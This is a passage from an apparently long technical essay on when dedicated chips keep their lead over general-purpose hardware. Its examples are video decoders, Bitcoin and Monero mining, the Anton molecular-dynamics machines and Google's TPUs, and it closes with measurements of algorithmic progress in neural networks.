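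Hardware decoding's lead is probably smaller on a phone. Kränzler and colleagues ran the software on a desktop Intel processor and the hardware on a small ARM board, so part of the gap comes from the difference between the machines. They also subtracted each machine's idle energy, whereas a phone's battery has to power the screen and radio too. An earlier study they cite, which measured whole devices, found that software decoding of HEVC used up to four times as much energy as hardware decoding.

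Devices first decode each new video standard in software. Streaming Media's *Software Decoding and the Future of Mobile Video* (2025) puts the percentage of mobile devices with AV1 decoding hardware in the "mid-to-low teens" seven years after the standard appeared, and the percentage with VVC hardware at zero. Meta sends AV1 to phones without the hardware anyway, which reduces its data traffic but drains viewers' batteries faster. By Kränzler and colleagues' figures, a device that switches from VP9 in hardware to AV1 in software downloads 44 per cent less data but uses about 25 times as much energy on decoding.

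### Mining Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger, and the winner receives new bitcoins. A miner takes a summary of the block, adds a counter, and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a random-looking 256-bit number. If the number falls below a target, the miner wins. Otherwise the miner changes the counter and tries again, because nobody knows a substantially better method than trial and error. At difficulty D, a win takes on average

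D × 2^32 attempts

Every 2,016 blocks the network adjusts the mining difficulty D so that one block appears about every ten minutes. Faster machines therefore give their owners a larger share of the new bitcoins without increasing the total, and miners whose electricity costs more than they earn switch off. To mine profitably, a GPU has to compete with the best mining machines in use.

SHA-256 suits a dedicated circuit very well because it consists of 64 rounds of 32-bit additions and bit operations and needs almost no memory. A designer can build a separate circuit for each round and connect them in a row, which then completes one attempt every clock cycle. Taylor (2017) traced how miners moved from CPUs to GPUs, then to FPGAs, and then to chips that only mine. Most of the figures below are based on his.

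| Hardware | In use | Joules per trillion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | about 3 million |
| GPU, AMD Radeon 5850 | 2010 | about 550,000 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 2011 | 45,000–70,000 |
| GPU, AMD Radeon 7970 | 2012 | about 300,000 |
| First dedicated chip, 130 nm | 2013 | 7,600 |
| BitFury chip, 55 nm | 2013 | 800 |
| BitFury chip, 16 nm | 2017 | 70 |
| Best machine on sale | 2024 | 12 |
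| Newest Bitmain machine | 2026 | about 9 |

The CPU figure is based on the assumption in Neumueller's *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (2023) that GPUs were about six times as efficient as CPUs. The Radeon 5850 figure comes from Bitcoin Wiki's *Non-specialized hardware comparison*, and the 2024 figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

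The fairest comparison is between the first dedicated chip and the Radeon 7970, which were on sale at the same time. The dedicated chip was 40 times as efficient, although its manufacturing process was several generations older (130 nanometres against 28). Taylor's larger figure of 8,000 for the 16-nanometre chips fits a comparison with the GPUs of 2010, but against the 7970 the ratio is about 4,300. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* gives an 827,000-fold gain between the first chips sold to the public and the newest, but the power and speed it lists for the two machines work out to a gain of 827-fold.

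The first Bitcoin mining chips were cheap to develop because the hashing circuit is small and the designer mostly copies it many times. Three founders started ASICMiner in July 2012, raised about $160,000 online and had working chips by the end of December. Masks for a rival's more advanced 65-nanometre chip cost about $500,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading-edge design costs.

Dedicated Bitcoin chips soon competed with one another. By 2017 Taylor had counted more than 37 attempts to build them. Mining difficulty rose so quickly that, at the rate he measured, a machine made 57 per cent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a late chip was nearly worthless. HashFast and CoinTerra reached 28 nanometres in late 2013, found that BitFury had already deployed large numbers of efficient chips, and went out of business. In a 2024 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative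 Finance, Bitmain machines supplied 82 per cent of the computing power.

The efficiency of Bitcoin mining chips rose about a hundredfold in the first four years, while designers moved from old manufacturing processes to the newest. From 2017 to 2026 it rose about eightfold, or 25 per cent a year. GPUs use the same newer processes, so that progress gives them no advantage over mining chips.

### Coins that changed their rules

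Other cryptocurrencies run similar lotteries with different hash functions, which is close to a natural experiment. Monero launched in 2014 with a function that needs 2 megabytes of memory for every attempt, about as much as a CPU core has in its cache. Its developers hoped this would make dedicated chips pointless, but Bitmain announced one in early 2018. In April the developers altered the function, and the chips could no longer mine Monero. They altered it again in October 2018 and March 2019, after jumps in the network's computing power suggested that somebody had new chips within months of the previous change.

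In November 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, in which each mining attempt generates and runs a series of random programs. The programs mix whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, take branches and read from a table of about 2 gigabytes. A chip that runs them efficiently needs to fetch and decode instructions, predict or tolerate branches, and cache data, so its designer ends up building something close to a CPU. Bitmain started selling a RandomX machine in 2023, but its advertised energy efficiency was roughly that of a good desktop processor. *Mining Hardware*, a guide from the mining company Kryptex, still lists RandomX as a job for CPUs.

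Monero's smaller market doesn't seem to explain this, because Litecoin is also a small coin and Kryptex reports that dedicated chips dominate Scrypt, its mining function. Scrypt also uses memory to discourage them, but Litecoin kept the function unchanged, which made investing in dedicated chips safe.

Ethereum is an example of the risk of owning a dedicated chip. Its mining function read constantly from a table of several gigabytes, so memory speed limited every machine, and GPUs did most of the mining even after dedicated miners appeared. On 15 September 2022 the network replaced mining with a system that chooses who adds blocks from among people who pledge coins as a deposit. GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers, but dedicated miners were useful only for a few much smaller coins.

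### Simulating molecules

Molecular dynamics simulates how the atoms of a protein and the surrounding water move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves each one slightly and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond of motion takes about 400 billion steps. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so extra processors can only reduce the time it takes to compute each step.

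David Shaw, who founded the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, set up a research company of the same name in 2002 to build machines only for molecular dynamics. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, by Shaw, Dror and colleagues, described the first one in 2009. The machine had 512 chips, each with 32 hardwired pipelines to compute the forces between pairs of nearby atoms and programmable cores for everything else. It simulated 1,031 microseconds of one small protein's motion, while the longest comparable simulation until then had covered 10 microseconds.

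Shaw and colleagues also changed the algorithm to suit the pipelines. Electric forces reach across the whole simulation, so programs usually calculate the short-range part pair by pair, up to a cutoff distance, and the smooth remainder on a grid with a Fourier transform. A longer cutoff allows a coarser grid. Raising the cutoff from 9 to 13 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and halving the grid's resolution moved work from the programmable cores to the pipelines, which cut Anton's time per step from 39 to 15 microseconds. The same change increased an ordinary processor core's time per step from 89 to 185 milliseconds.

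With each machine at its better setting, Anton was about 5,700 times as fast as one core, which makes each Anton chip about as fast as 11 cores. Much of Anton's lead came from its network rather than its arithmetic, so 5,700 cores could not have replaced it. The test had only about 24,000 atoms, so each core would have had about four and spent most of its time waiting for messages, which took microseconds on an ordinary cluster and tens of nanoseconds on Anton.

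The company has since built two successors:

| Machine | Simulated system | Anton, microseconds a day | Best general-purpose machine of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton 1, 2009 | about 24,000 atoms | 15 | about 0.15 |
| Anton 2, 2014 | about 24,000 atoms | 85 | about 0.5 |
| Anton 3, 2021 | 1 million atoms | 100 | less than 1 |

The last column is based on the company's own statements of its lead, which were about 100 times, then 180 times, then more than 100 times. For the Anton 3 comparison, *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) relies largely on published results for GPUs and supercomputers. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) adds that the machine uses about a tenth of the energy. The lead is smaller when single chips are compared. Press coverage reposted in the forum thread *Curiosidades de hardware* describes one Anton 3 chip as about ten times as fast as Nvidia's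 A100, the leading GPU of 2020, on the same code.

The designers made Anton more programmable over time. Between the first and third machines, the number of pipelines on a chip rose from 32 to 528, and the number of programmable cores rose from 13 to 528. Although the laws of motion are fixed, the approximations that make them practical to compute can change. In *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling*, Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal (2025) explain the cores partly as a "hedge against algorithmic uncertainty", including bugs.

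Machine learning has answered one of the questions Anton's builders had in mind. In 2009 they gave protein folding, the process by which proteins take their three-dimensional shapes, as a reason to run longer simulations. Since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, has predicted the final shape of most proteins from their sequence, usually within hours on a GPU. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over decades. It does not predict how a protein folds, how long folding takes, or how the protein moves afterwards, and no comparable collection of measured motions exists.

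Newer neural networks are starting to do some of this work too. Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) generates the range of shapes a protein takes at equilibrium in a tiny fraction of the time a simulation needs, but it doesn't show the order or speed of the changes. It also depends on simulation, since its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion. Biologists still want simulations. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, which offers free time on an Anton 3 for non-commercial biomedical research, was inviting proposals in July 2025 (Madrid 2025, *NOW OPEN*).

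A bigger threat to Anton's pipelines may be a change in how chemists calculate the forces between atoms. They increasingly use neural networks trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. These networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, while Anton's pipelines are built around simple functions of the distance between two atoms. If the networks become accurate and fast enough to be the normal choice, the change in algorithm will favour GPUs.

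### A fixed computation, and someone to pay

Chess chips were overtaken even though the rules of chess have been fixed for centuries, because those rules define a win but not how to find a good move. Programmers could therefore find methods that the chips could not use. By contrast, a video standard fixes the decoder's output down to the last bit, and Bitcoin's rules leave miners no known alternative to computing SHA-256 over and over. Physics fixes less than either, so Anton, the molecular-dynamics machine, is the most programmable of the three.

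Someone also has to pay for new designs, because a chip that is never redesigned falls behind even when its task does not change. Phone makers spread the cost of a decoder over more than a billion phones a year. Bitcoin miners were earning about $563 million a year in 2016, according to *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016), which argues that any computation will attract more specialised hardware as the cost of running it grows. Anton has no such market, but its owner has funded three generations in about two decades.

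A third condition is that users keep benefiting from more speed or efficiency. General-purpose chips often win by becoming good enough, as they did for typing and for reading cheques. But miners can always use more efficiency, biologists can always use longer simulations, and playing video in software drains a phone's battery faster than using a dedicated circuit, even when the software plays it smoothly.

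Floating-point coprocessors met all three conditions but still disappeared. In 1980 Intel began selling the 8087, a separate chip that did arithmetic on numbers with fractions about 100 times as fast as a program running on the 8086 processor. Its number format became the basis of a 1985 international standard that most computers still follow. Millions of PCs had an empty socket for such a chip, and engineers and spreadsheet users had plenty of work for it. CPUs were getting 52 per cent faster each year, so software would have needed 11 years to match the original 8087, and Intel kept releasing faster coprocessors.

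Then in 1989 Intel put the floating-point circuits inside the 486 processor. The 8087 had about 45,000 transistors and the 486 about 1.2 million, so including them no longer took up much of the chip. Moving them onto the processor also removed a growing delay, because sending numbers to another chip and back could take longer than the arithmetic. Software did not replace the dedicated circuit, which every PC processor still has, but the separate chip lost its market, as did companies such as Weitek that had made rival coprocessors. Phone makers also put the video decoder on the main chip, but as a separate block, because a processor can send it a whole frame at a time.

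## GPUs, Google's TPU and chips built for convolutional networks, 2009 to 2022

Neural networks came back on the programmable graphics chips that gamers had paid for. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, published two years after Nvidia released CUDA, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) cut the time needed to train a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. For sparse coding, another way to learn patterns from unlabelled data, they devised a parallel algorithm that was 5 to 16 times as fast as earlier methods.

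In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, in five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, neither of which had a matrix unit. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Researchers then moved to GPUs in large numbers.

### Google's first TPU

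Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran on spare CPUs at almost no cost. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech, Google would need twice as much data-centre capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google responded by buying GPUs for training and building its own chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it aimed to make ten times as cost-effective as a GPU. The team designed, checked, built and installed the TPU in 15 months.

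The TPU's matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that works as a systolic array, like the one in Siemens's SYNAPSE-1. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid, one per multiplier, and inputs then stream through from the left. Once inputs fill the grid, 256 finished sums leave the bottom at every clock cycle. A separate circuit applies the activation function and stores the results on the chip as inputs for the next layer.

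The TPU's grid has 65,536 multipliers. At 700 megahertz, counting multiplications and additions separately, its peak speed is 65,536 × 2 × 0.7 billion = 92 trillion operations a second. A single 12-byte instruction can process a batch of 200 inputs, which takes 13 million multiplications, so the energy spent on instructions is negligible. The server's CPU sends the instructions, as CPUs once did for floating-point coprocessors, so the TPU does not fetch them itself. Control circuits take up 2 per cent of the chip.

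The chip could fit this many multipliers because they work on 8-bit integers. Multiplying these takes a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers, and adding them takes a thirteenth of the energy. To finish the chip quickly, the designers left out floating-point arithmetic, support for training and any way to skip multiplications by zero.

### The TPU against a CPU and a GPU

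Jouppi and colleagues used six of Google's own networks to compare the TPU with two chips in the company's data centres in 2015, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two chips on an Nvidia K80 card. In July 2016, fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes in every output of the previous layer, made up 61 per cent of the TPUs' work. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, made up 29 per cent, and convolutional networks 5 per cent.

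| Network | Type | GPU speed (CPU = 1) | TPU speed (CPU = 1) | Share of TPU's peak speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | fully connected | 2.5 | 41.0 | 13% |
| MLP1 | fully connected | 0.3 | 18.5 | 11% |
| LSTM0 | recurrent | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4% |
| LSTM1 | recurrent | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3% |
| CNN0 | convolutional | 1.6 | 40.3 | 93% |
| CNN1 | convolutional | 2.7 | 71.0 | 15% |

The TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, on an average weighted by how much Google used each network. It did 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 29 times as much as the GPU, counting only the accelerator's own power. Those figures fall to 34 and 16 when the host server's power is included.

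Memory held back most of the networks. A chip's speed cannot exceed

min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

MLP0 handles 200 inputs at a time, so it uses each one-byte weight 200 times. The TPU's memory delivered 34 billion bytes a second, enough for 6.8 trillion multiplications a second, or 13.6 trillion operations counting the additions. The measured speed was 12.3 trillion operations a second. Google's engineers estimated that the K80's faster memory would have made the TPU about three times as fast, while a grid twice as wide would have made it slightly slower.

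Several choices in the comparison favoured the TPU. The CPU ran floating-point code, and the one network Google had rewritten for the CPU's 8-bit vector instructions ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others gained as much, the TPU's lead over the CPU would fall from 29 times to about 8. Google also compared the TPU with an ageing GPU, the K80, and excluded newer ones that lacked error protection for their memory. A later Nvidia GPU, the P40, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the TPU's peak.

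The TPU's lead also depended on response time. MLP0 had to answer within 7 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, which kept batches small. Under that limit the TPU handled 225,000 requests a second and the GPU 13,461, a ratio of 17. With larger batches and slightly slower answers, the ratio would have been 7.7. The higher figure is the right one for Google, whose services needed fast answers, but a buyer processing photographs overnight would have seen less than half that lead.

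### Training, floating point and a changing workload

Google's second TPU, deployed in 2017, could train networks. Its 16-bit number format, bfloat16, keeps the 8 exponent bits of a 32-bit number, so it has about the same range and can represent the very small corrections made during training. It is less precise because it keeps only 7 of the 23 bits that hold the digits.

In early 2015, while the engineers were still designing this chip, other Google researchers published batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values by their average and spread and can cut training time up to 14-fold. To support it, the engineers enlarged the unit that handles lists of numbers and added an instruction for the inverse square root. If the method had appeared a year or two later, it would have been too late to change the chip's design.

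Google also brought floating point to inference. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, explain that converting a network to 8-bit integers could reduce its accuracy by 1 per cent, a loss developers were no longer willing to accept. The TPUv4i, an inference chip of 2020, therefore supports both 8-bit integers and floating point. The memory and arithmetic that Google's networks needed were also growing by about half each year. At that rate, a chip that takes two years to build and is used for three would end up running networks 7.6 times as large as those its designers started with.

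The mix of networks changed as quickly as their size. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, give the percentage of TPUs running each type:

| Type of network | July 2016, inference | April 2019, training and inference | February 2020, inference | October 2022, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and recommendation | 61 | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Recurrent | 29 | 21 | 29 | 2 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
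| Transformer | 0 | 21 | 28 | 57 |

The columns mix training with inference, which exaggerates some of the changes. Recurrent networks had the same share of inference in 2020 as in 2016, and their fall to 2 per cent was in training alone. But transformers went from nothing to more than a quarter of inference in three and a half years. Circuits built only for recurrent networks would have been nearly useless for training by 2022.

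Google did specialise one part of the TPU v4 for recommendation networks, which choose advertisements and videos. These networks look up rows in enormous tables, and a matrix unit does not help with that. Special processors for the lookups take up 5 per cent of the chip, and they made one recommendation network 5 to 7 times as fast as when its tables stayed in the servers' ordinary memory.

### Chips for convolution

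Most academic designers had meanwhile concentrated on convolutional networks. According to Jouppi and colleagues, all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at the main computer architecture conference of 2016 focused on them, when these networks made up 5 per cent of the work on Google's TPUs.

Convolution appeals to chip designers because it reuses each weight many times. A 3-by-3 filter sliding over a 100-by-100-pixel image uses each weight about 10,000 times. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023), a survey, puts the energy needed to read a number from off-chip memory at about 200 times that of a multiplication, and from an on-chip buffer at about 6 times. A convolution chip can therefore save most of its energy by keeping each number close to the multipliers until it is no longer needed.

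Eyeriss, a chip from MIT, ran convolutions on 168 small processors, each with its own memory. Three processors in a column compute one row of the output for a 3-by-3 filter. The first holds the filter's top row and slides it along row 1 of the image, the second slides the middle row along row 2, and the third slides the bottom row along row 3. The column adds their results. The next column does the same for image rows 2 to 4, so neighbouring processors can share a row of pixels. Eyeriss ran AlexNet on about 35 images a second using 0.28 watts, little enough for a phone.

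ShiDianNao, a Chinese design, connected the accelerator directly to a camera sensor so that pictures never passed through the main memory. Its designers did not manufacture it, but Cambricon, a company that grew out of the same research, supplied the neural-network unit in Huawei's Kirin 970 phone chip of 2017. Apple put its first Neural Engine into the iPhone in the same year. These units had a stable workload, recognising faces and improving photographs, and phone makers could redesign them with each new main chip.

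Other designers tried to skip multiplications by zero. Many networks use a curve called ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. In tests of one such chip design, Cnvlutin, 44 per cent of the inputs to the multipliers were zero. Skipping them all would make the chip at most 1 / 0.56 = 1.8 times as fast, and Cnvlutin was 1.4 times as fast. The Efficient Inference Engine ran networks from which researchers had already removed about nine-tenths of the weights. But BERT, Google's language model of 2018, replaced ReLU with a smooth curve, GELU, whose results are rarely exactly zero, so a chip like Cnvlutin would run BERT very little faster by skipping zeros.

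Image networks changed too. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution over 256 channels, or feature maps, takes 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 multiplications for each output number. Google's MobileNet of 2017 filtered each channel separately and then mixed the channels, which takes 9 + 256 = 265, or 8.7 times fewer. The speedup on a wide grid of multipliers is smaller, because the first step combines only nine numbers at a time and leaves most of the grid idle.

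### What the transformer changed

A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time, and each step has to wait for the last. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the words together. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version of BERT. A layer then works as follows:

1. It multiplies the lists by three matrices of weights, which gives every word a *query*, a *key* and a *value*.
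2. It takes the dot product of every query with every key, which gives a score for each pair of words.
3. It applies *softmax* to each word's scores. Softmax replaces a score x with e^x and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.
4. It uses these fractions to take a weighted average of the values. Steps 2 to 4 are called *attention*.
5. It passes each word's result through two larger matrices of weights, with a curve such as GELU between them.

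After the attention steps and again after step 5, *layer normalisation* subtracts the average of each word's numbers and divides by their spread.

Steps 1 and 5 are large matrix products with fixed weights, which is the work Google had built the TPU to do. Attention instead multiplies two matrices that the network has just computed. The first TPU read its weights from a separate memory that it treated as constant, and none of its five main instructions could load a computed result into the grid as weights.

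The number of scores also grows with the square of the text's length. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* reports that the two products inside attention account for 10 per cent of BERT's arithmetic operations at 512 words or word pieces, and 46 per cent at 4,096.

Softmax, normalisation and the other small steps are 0.4 per cent of BERT's arithmetic at 512 words but 37 per cent of its memory traffic. In a convolutional network, a chip can apply ReLU to each sum as it leaves the grid and build batch normalisation into the weights beforehand, but softmax and layer normalisation need a whole row of results before they can finish their first output.

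Memory bandwidth is an even greater problem when a transformer generates text, because it produces one word at a time. For each word, the chip has to load all the weights, and it does only about two operations with each. The TPU v4's memory delivers 1.2 trillion bytes a second, so with one-byte weights the chip can do about 2.4 trillion operations a second for a single user, less than 1 per cent of its peak of 275 trillion. Serving many users at once raises that share, because the chip can use each weight it loads for all of them.

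Training puts less strain on memory, but matrix products still take a smaller share of the time than their share of the operations suggests. *Demystifying BERT* (2021) found that they took 60 per cent of BERT's training time on a GPU in 32-bit arithmetic, and 45 per cent with 16-bit arithmetic where possible. In the second case, by Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast matrix unit would make training only 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 times as fast.

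### A convolution chip runs BERT

*Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* also tested an older design, a typical convolution chip with a 16-by-16 grid of 8-bit multipliers, produced with the accelerator generator *Gemmini* (2019). The chip ran image networks at or near real-time speed, but on BERT it used far less than 1 per cent of its multiplying capacity.

The grid worked reasonably well, at 74 per cent of capacity during the matrix products. But the chip had no circuits for softmax, layer normalisation or GELU, so for these it had to convert its whole numbers to floating point, send them to the CPU and convert the results back. Work other than matrix products took at least 96 per cent of the running time.

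The researchers then moved memory from the buffer that holds inputs and weights to the one that collects sums. This suits attention's large tables of scores, and it cut the time for matrix products by 36 per cent without adding memory. They also switched to a version of BERT that uses integer arithmetic to approximate softmax, GELU and the square root in normalisation, and added circuits to run it. The chip became 39.6 times as fast and only 14 per cent larger.

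This was a simulated design paired with a weak CPU, so we can infer little about any chip on sale from the factor of 40. But *Gemmini* also reports an accelerator losing most of its lead on a transformer. One of its designs was 2,670 times as fast as a simple CPU on an image network and still 144 times as fast on BERT. The problem was also easy to fix, provided the designers could make a new chip.

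### A network that fitted neither GPUs nor TPUs

Transformers suited existing hardware fairly well, but a design that suits it badly may never be tested fairly. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) gives the example of capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues had been developing. Instead of the single numbers that an ordinary convolutional network passes between its layers, a capsule network can pass small matrices, such as 4 by 4, each describing the position and orientation of part of an object.

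The capsule networks tested needed about a quarter as much arithmetic as comparable convolutional networks and a sixteenth as many weights. Yet they ran much more slowly in the two leading frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes. A CPU handled the calculation reasonably well. GPUs and TPUs are fast mainly when they use a small set of routines that experts have tuned by hand for large matrix products and standard convolutions. Capsule networks use convolutions of small matrices, which had no such routine, so the frameworks had to rearrange and copy the data to use the existing ones.

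Barham and Isard blame the software as much as the chips, and a patient programmer could have written a fast GPU routine for capsule networks. Capsule networks had also not beaten convolutional ones on large image collections, which would have been reason enough for many researchers to ignore them. But few people will spend weeks tuning code to find out whether an idea works.

### GPU makers add matrix units

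Nvidia answered the TPU in 2017 with the V100, its first GPU with matrix units. The chip had 640 of them, and each could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 128 operations. At 1.53 gigahertz, the units could together perform 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit floating point. The P100, Nvidia's top GPU of the year before, could perform 21 trillion.

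A sixfold gain in one generation was far more than GPUs had been getting from better manufacturing. Nvidia, like Intel with MMX, had put the accelerators' method into a kind of chip people were already buying, and the V100 could still run every CUDA program. It trained standard test networks about as fast as Google's TPU v3 of 2018.

The next pair of chips, both from 2020, were the TPU v4 and Nvidia's A100. Google's paper *TPU v4* compares them on MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which Google and Nvidia each submitted their own results. In systems of about 4,000 chips, the TPU was 1.15 times as fast as the A100 at training BERT and 1.67 times as fast at training an image network. In systems of 64 chips, the A100 used 1.9 and 1.3 times as much power on the same two tasks. Together, these figures give the TPU about 2.2 times the A100's work per watt on both.

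In five years, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over a GPU of the same date shrank from between 14 and 29 times to about 2 times, although the earlier figures are for inference and the later one is for training. The remaining advantage probably comes from the design. The TPU v4's grids are 128 multipliers wide and use each input 128 times before fetching another, while the A100's use it 4 times. The A100 also has a 27-megabyte store for the thousands of threads it keeps in progress, which is a hundred times larger than the TPU's equivalent.

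### Nervana, Wave Computing and Graphcore

The start-ups that set out to beat GPUs in these years had to sell their chips, whereas Google could use its own. Nervana Systems, founded in 2014, first wrote GPU software, and in 2015 its convolution routines ran faster than Nvidia's in public tests. Intel bought the company in 2016 for a reported $350 million or more. Nervana's first chip used an unusual number format in which all the numbers in a matrix share one exponent. Intel never sold that chip widely, and its successor, which used bfloat16 instead, came out in late 2019, more than two years after Nvidia's V100. Weeks later Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, a rival start-up, and in early 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. The long delay was a technical failure, but Intel cancelled the chip as a choice between two product lines it owned.

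Wave Computing's chip had 16,000 small processors and ran without a central clock. In 2018 the company bought MIPS, an old processor business with little connection to neural networks. By February 2020 Wave had published no training time for a standard network, so outsiders cannot tell how good its chip was. It ran out of money and filed for bankruptcy that April. After the bankruptcy, it kept the MIPS business and renamed itself MIPS.

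Investors valued Graphcore, a British company, at about $2.8 billion in 2020. Its chip, the IPU, had 1,472 processors and 900 megabytes of on-chip memory, but no fast memory beside the chip. The processors could reach on-chip data quickly and with little energy, which suits small or irregular networks. In the MLPerf benchmarks, however, 256 TPU v4s trained BERT 4.3 times as fast as 256 IPUs and an image network 4.5 times as fast, although the TPU's peak speed was only 1.1 times as high.

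Large language models made the IPU's lack of fast off-chip memory a bigger handicap. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 350 gigabytes, enough to fill the on-chip memory of about 390 IPUs. Graphcore's systems could keep weights in ordinary memory outside the chip, but access to it was much slower.

Graphcore had commercial troubles as well. Customers had years of code written for Nvidia's chips. Graphcore's revenue had already fallen to $2.7 million in 2022, against a loss of more than $200 million, when US export rules led it to close most of its Chinese business in 2023. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in 2024. Programmers might have accepted unfamiliar software for a chip several times as fast as a GPU, but Graphcore's was slower on the networks they most wanted to train.

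## Measuring software progress and modelling when a dedicated chip pays, 2018 to 2026

The formula for how long a lead lasts uses the yearly rate at which general-purpose computing improves, and software accounts for part of that rate. Chip makers publish the speed of their hardware, but software has no equivalent published figure, so researchers have to pick a level of performance and work out how much less computing each newer program needs to reach it.

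### How fast neural-network software improves

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to train a network to the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen 44-fold, a gain in efficiency of about 72 per cent a year. Moore's law, the doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period, or 41 per cent a year.

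The saving has two parts, because a network can need fewer passes through the training pictures or less arithmetic in each pass:

| Network | Passes, times fewer than AlexNet | Operations per pass, times fewer | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet but needed less in total. The measured gain depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold.

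Software in some older fields has improved at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown cite a benchmark of mixed-integer programming, a method for planning and scheduling, on which commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. The head of a company that sold such a program designed the benchmark. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the usual gain across many fields at a doubling every one to two years.

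Estimates for language models are higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score C, and related it to the number of operations F used to train each model:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises when a developer scales up training without changing the method, and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in one family share a training recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of

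e^(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

The estimate is fragile because k is in the exponent and is based on four models per family. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, because they lack the data to test this. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more.

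*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress was 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and it includes training done after pretraining. The earlier standard figure, about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, covered only pretraining.

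The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, a sixfold yearly software gain would account for 53 per cent of the growth in effective computing, and a threefold gain for 41 per cent. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. His evidence, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

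Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These measures of software progress count only the computing used in the final training run, but laboratories also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. Some of what looks like software progress therefore comes from earlier use of hardware.

### Which savings reach a dedicated chip

If none of these gains carried over to dedicated chips, a chip with a tenfold lead over GPUs would lose it in 14 months, assuming GPU hardware improves by 20 per cent a year and GPU software improves sixfold a year. Google has kept building TPUs for more than a decade, so most of the software gains must carry over.

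A network that needs fewer training passes, as EfficientNet does, saves time on every chip that can run it. EfficientNet also needs less arithmetic per pass, but this saves less time on chips with a wide multiplier grid because the network, like MobileNet, leaves much of the grid idle.

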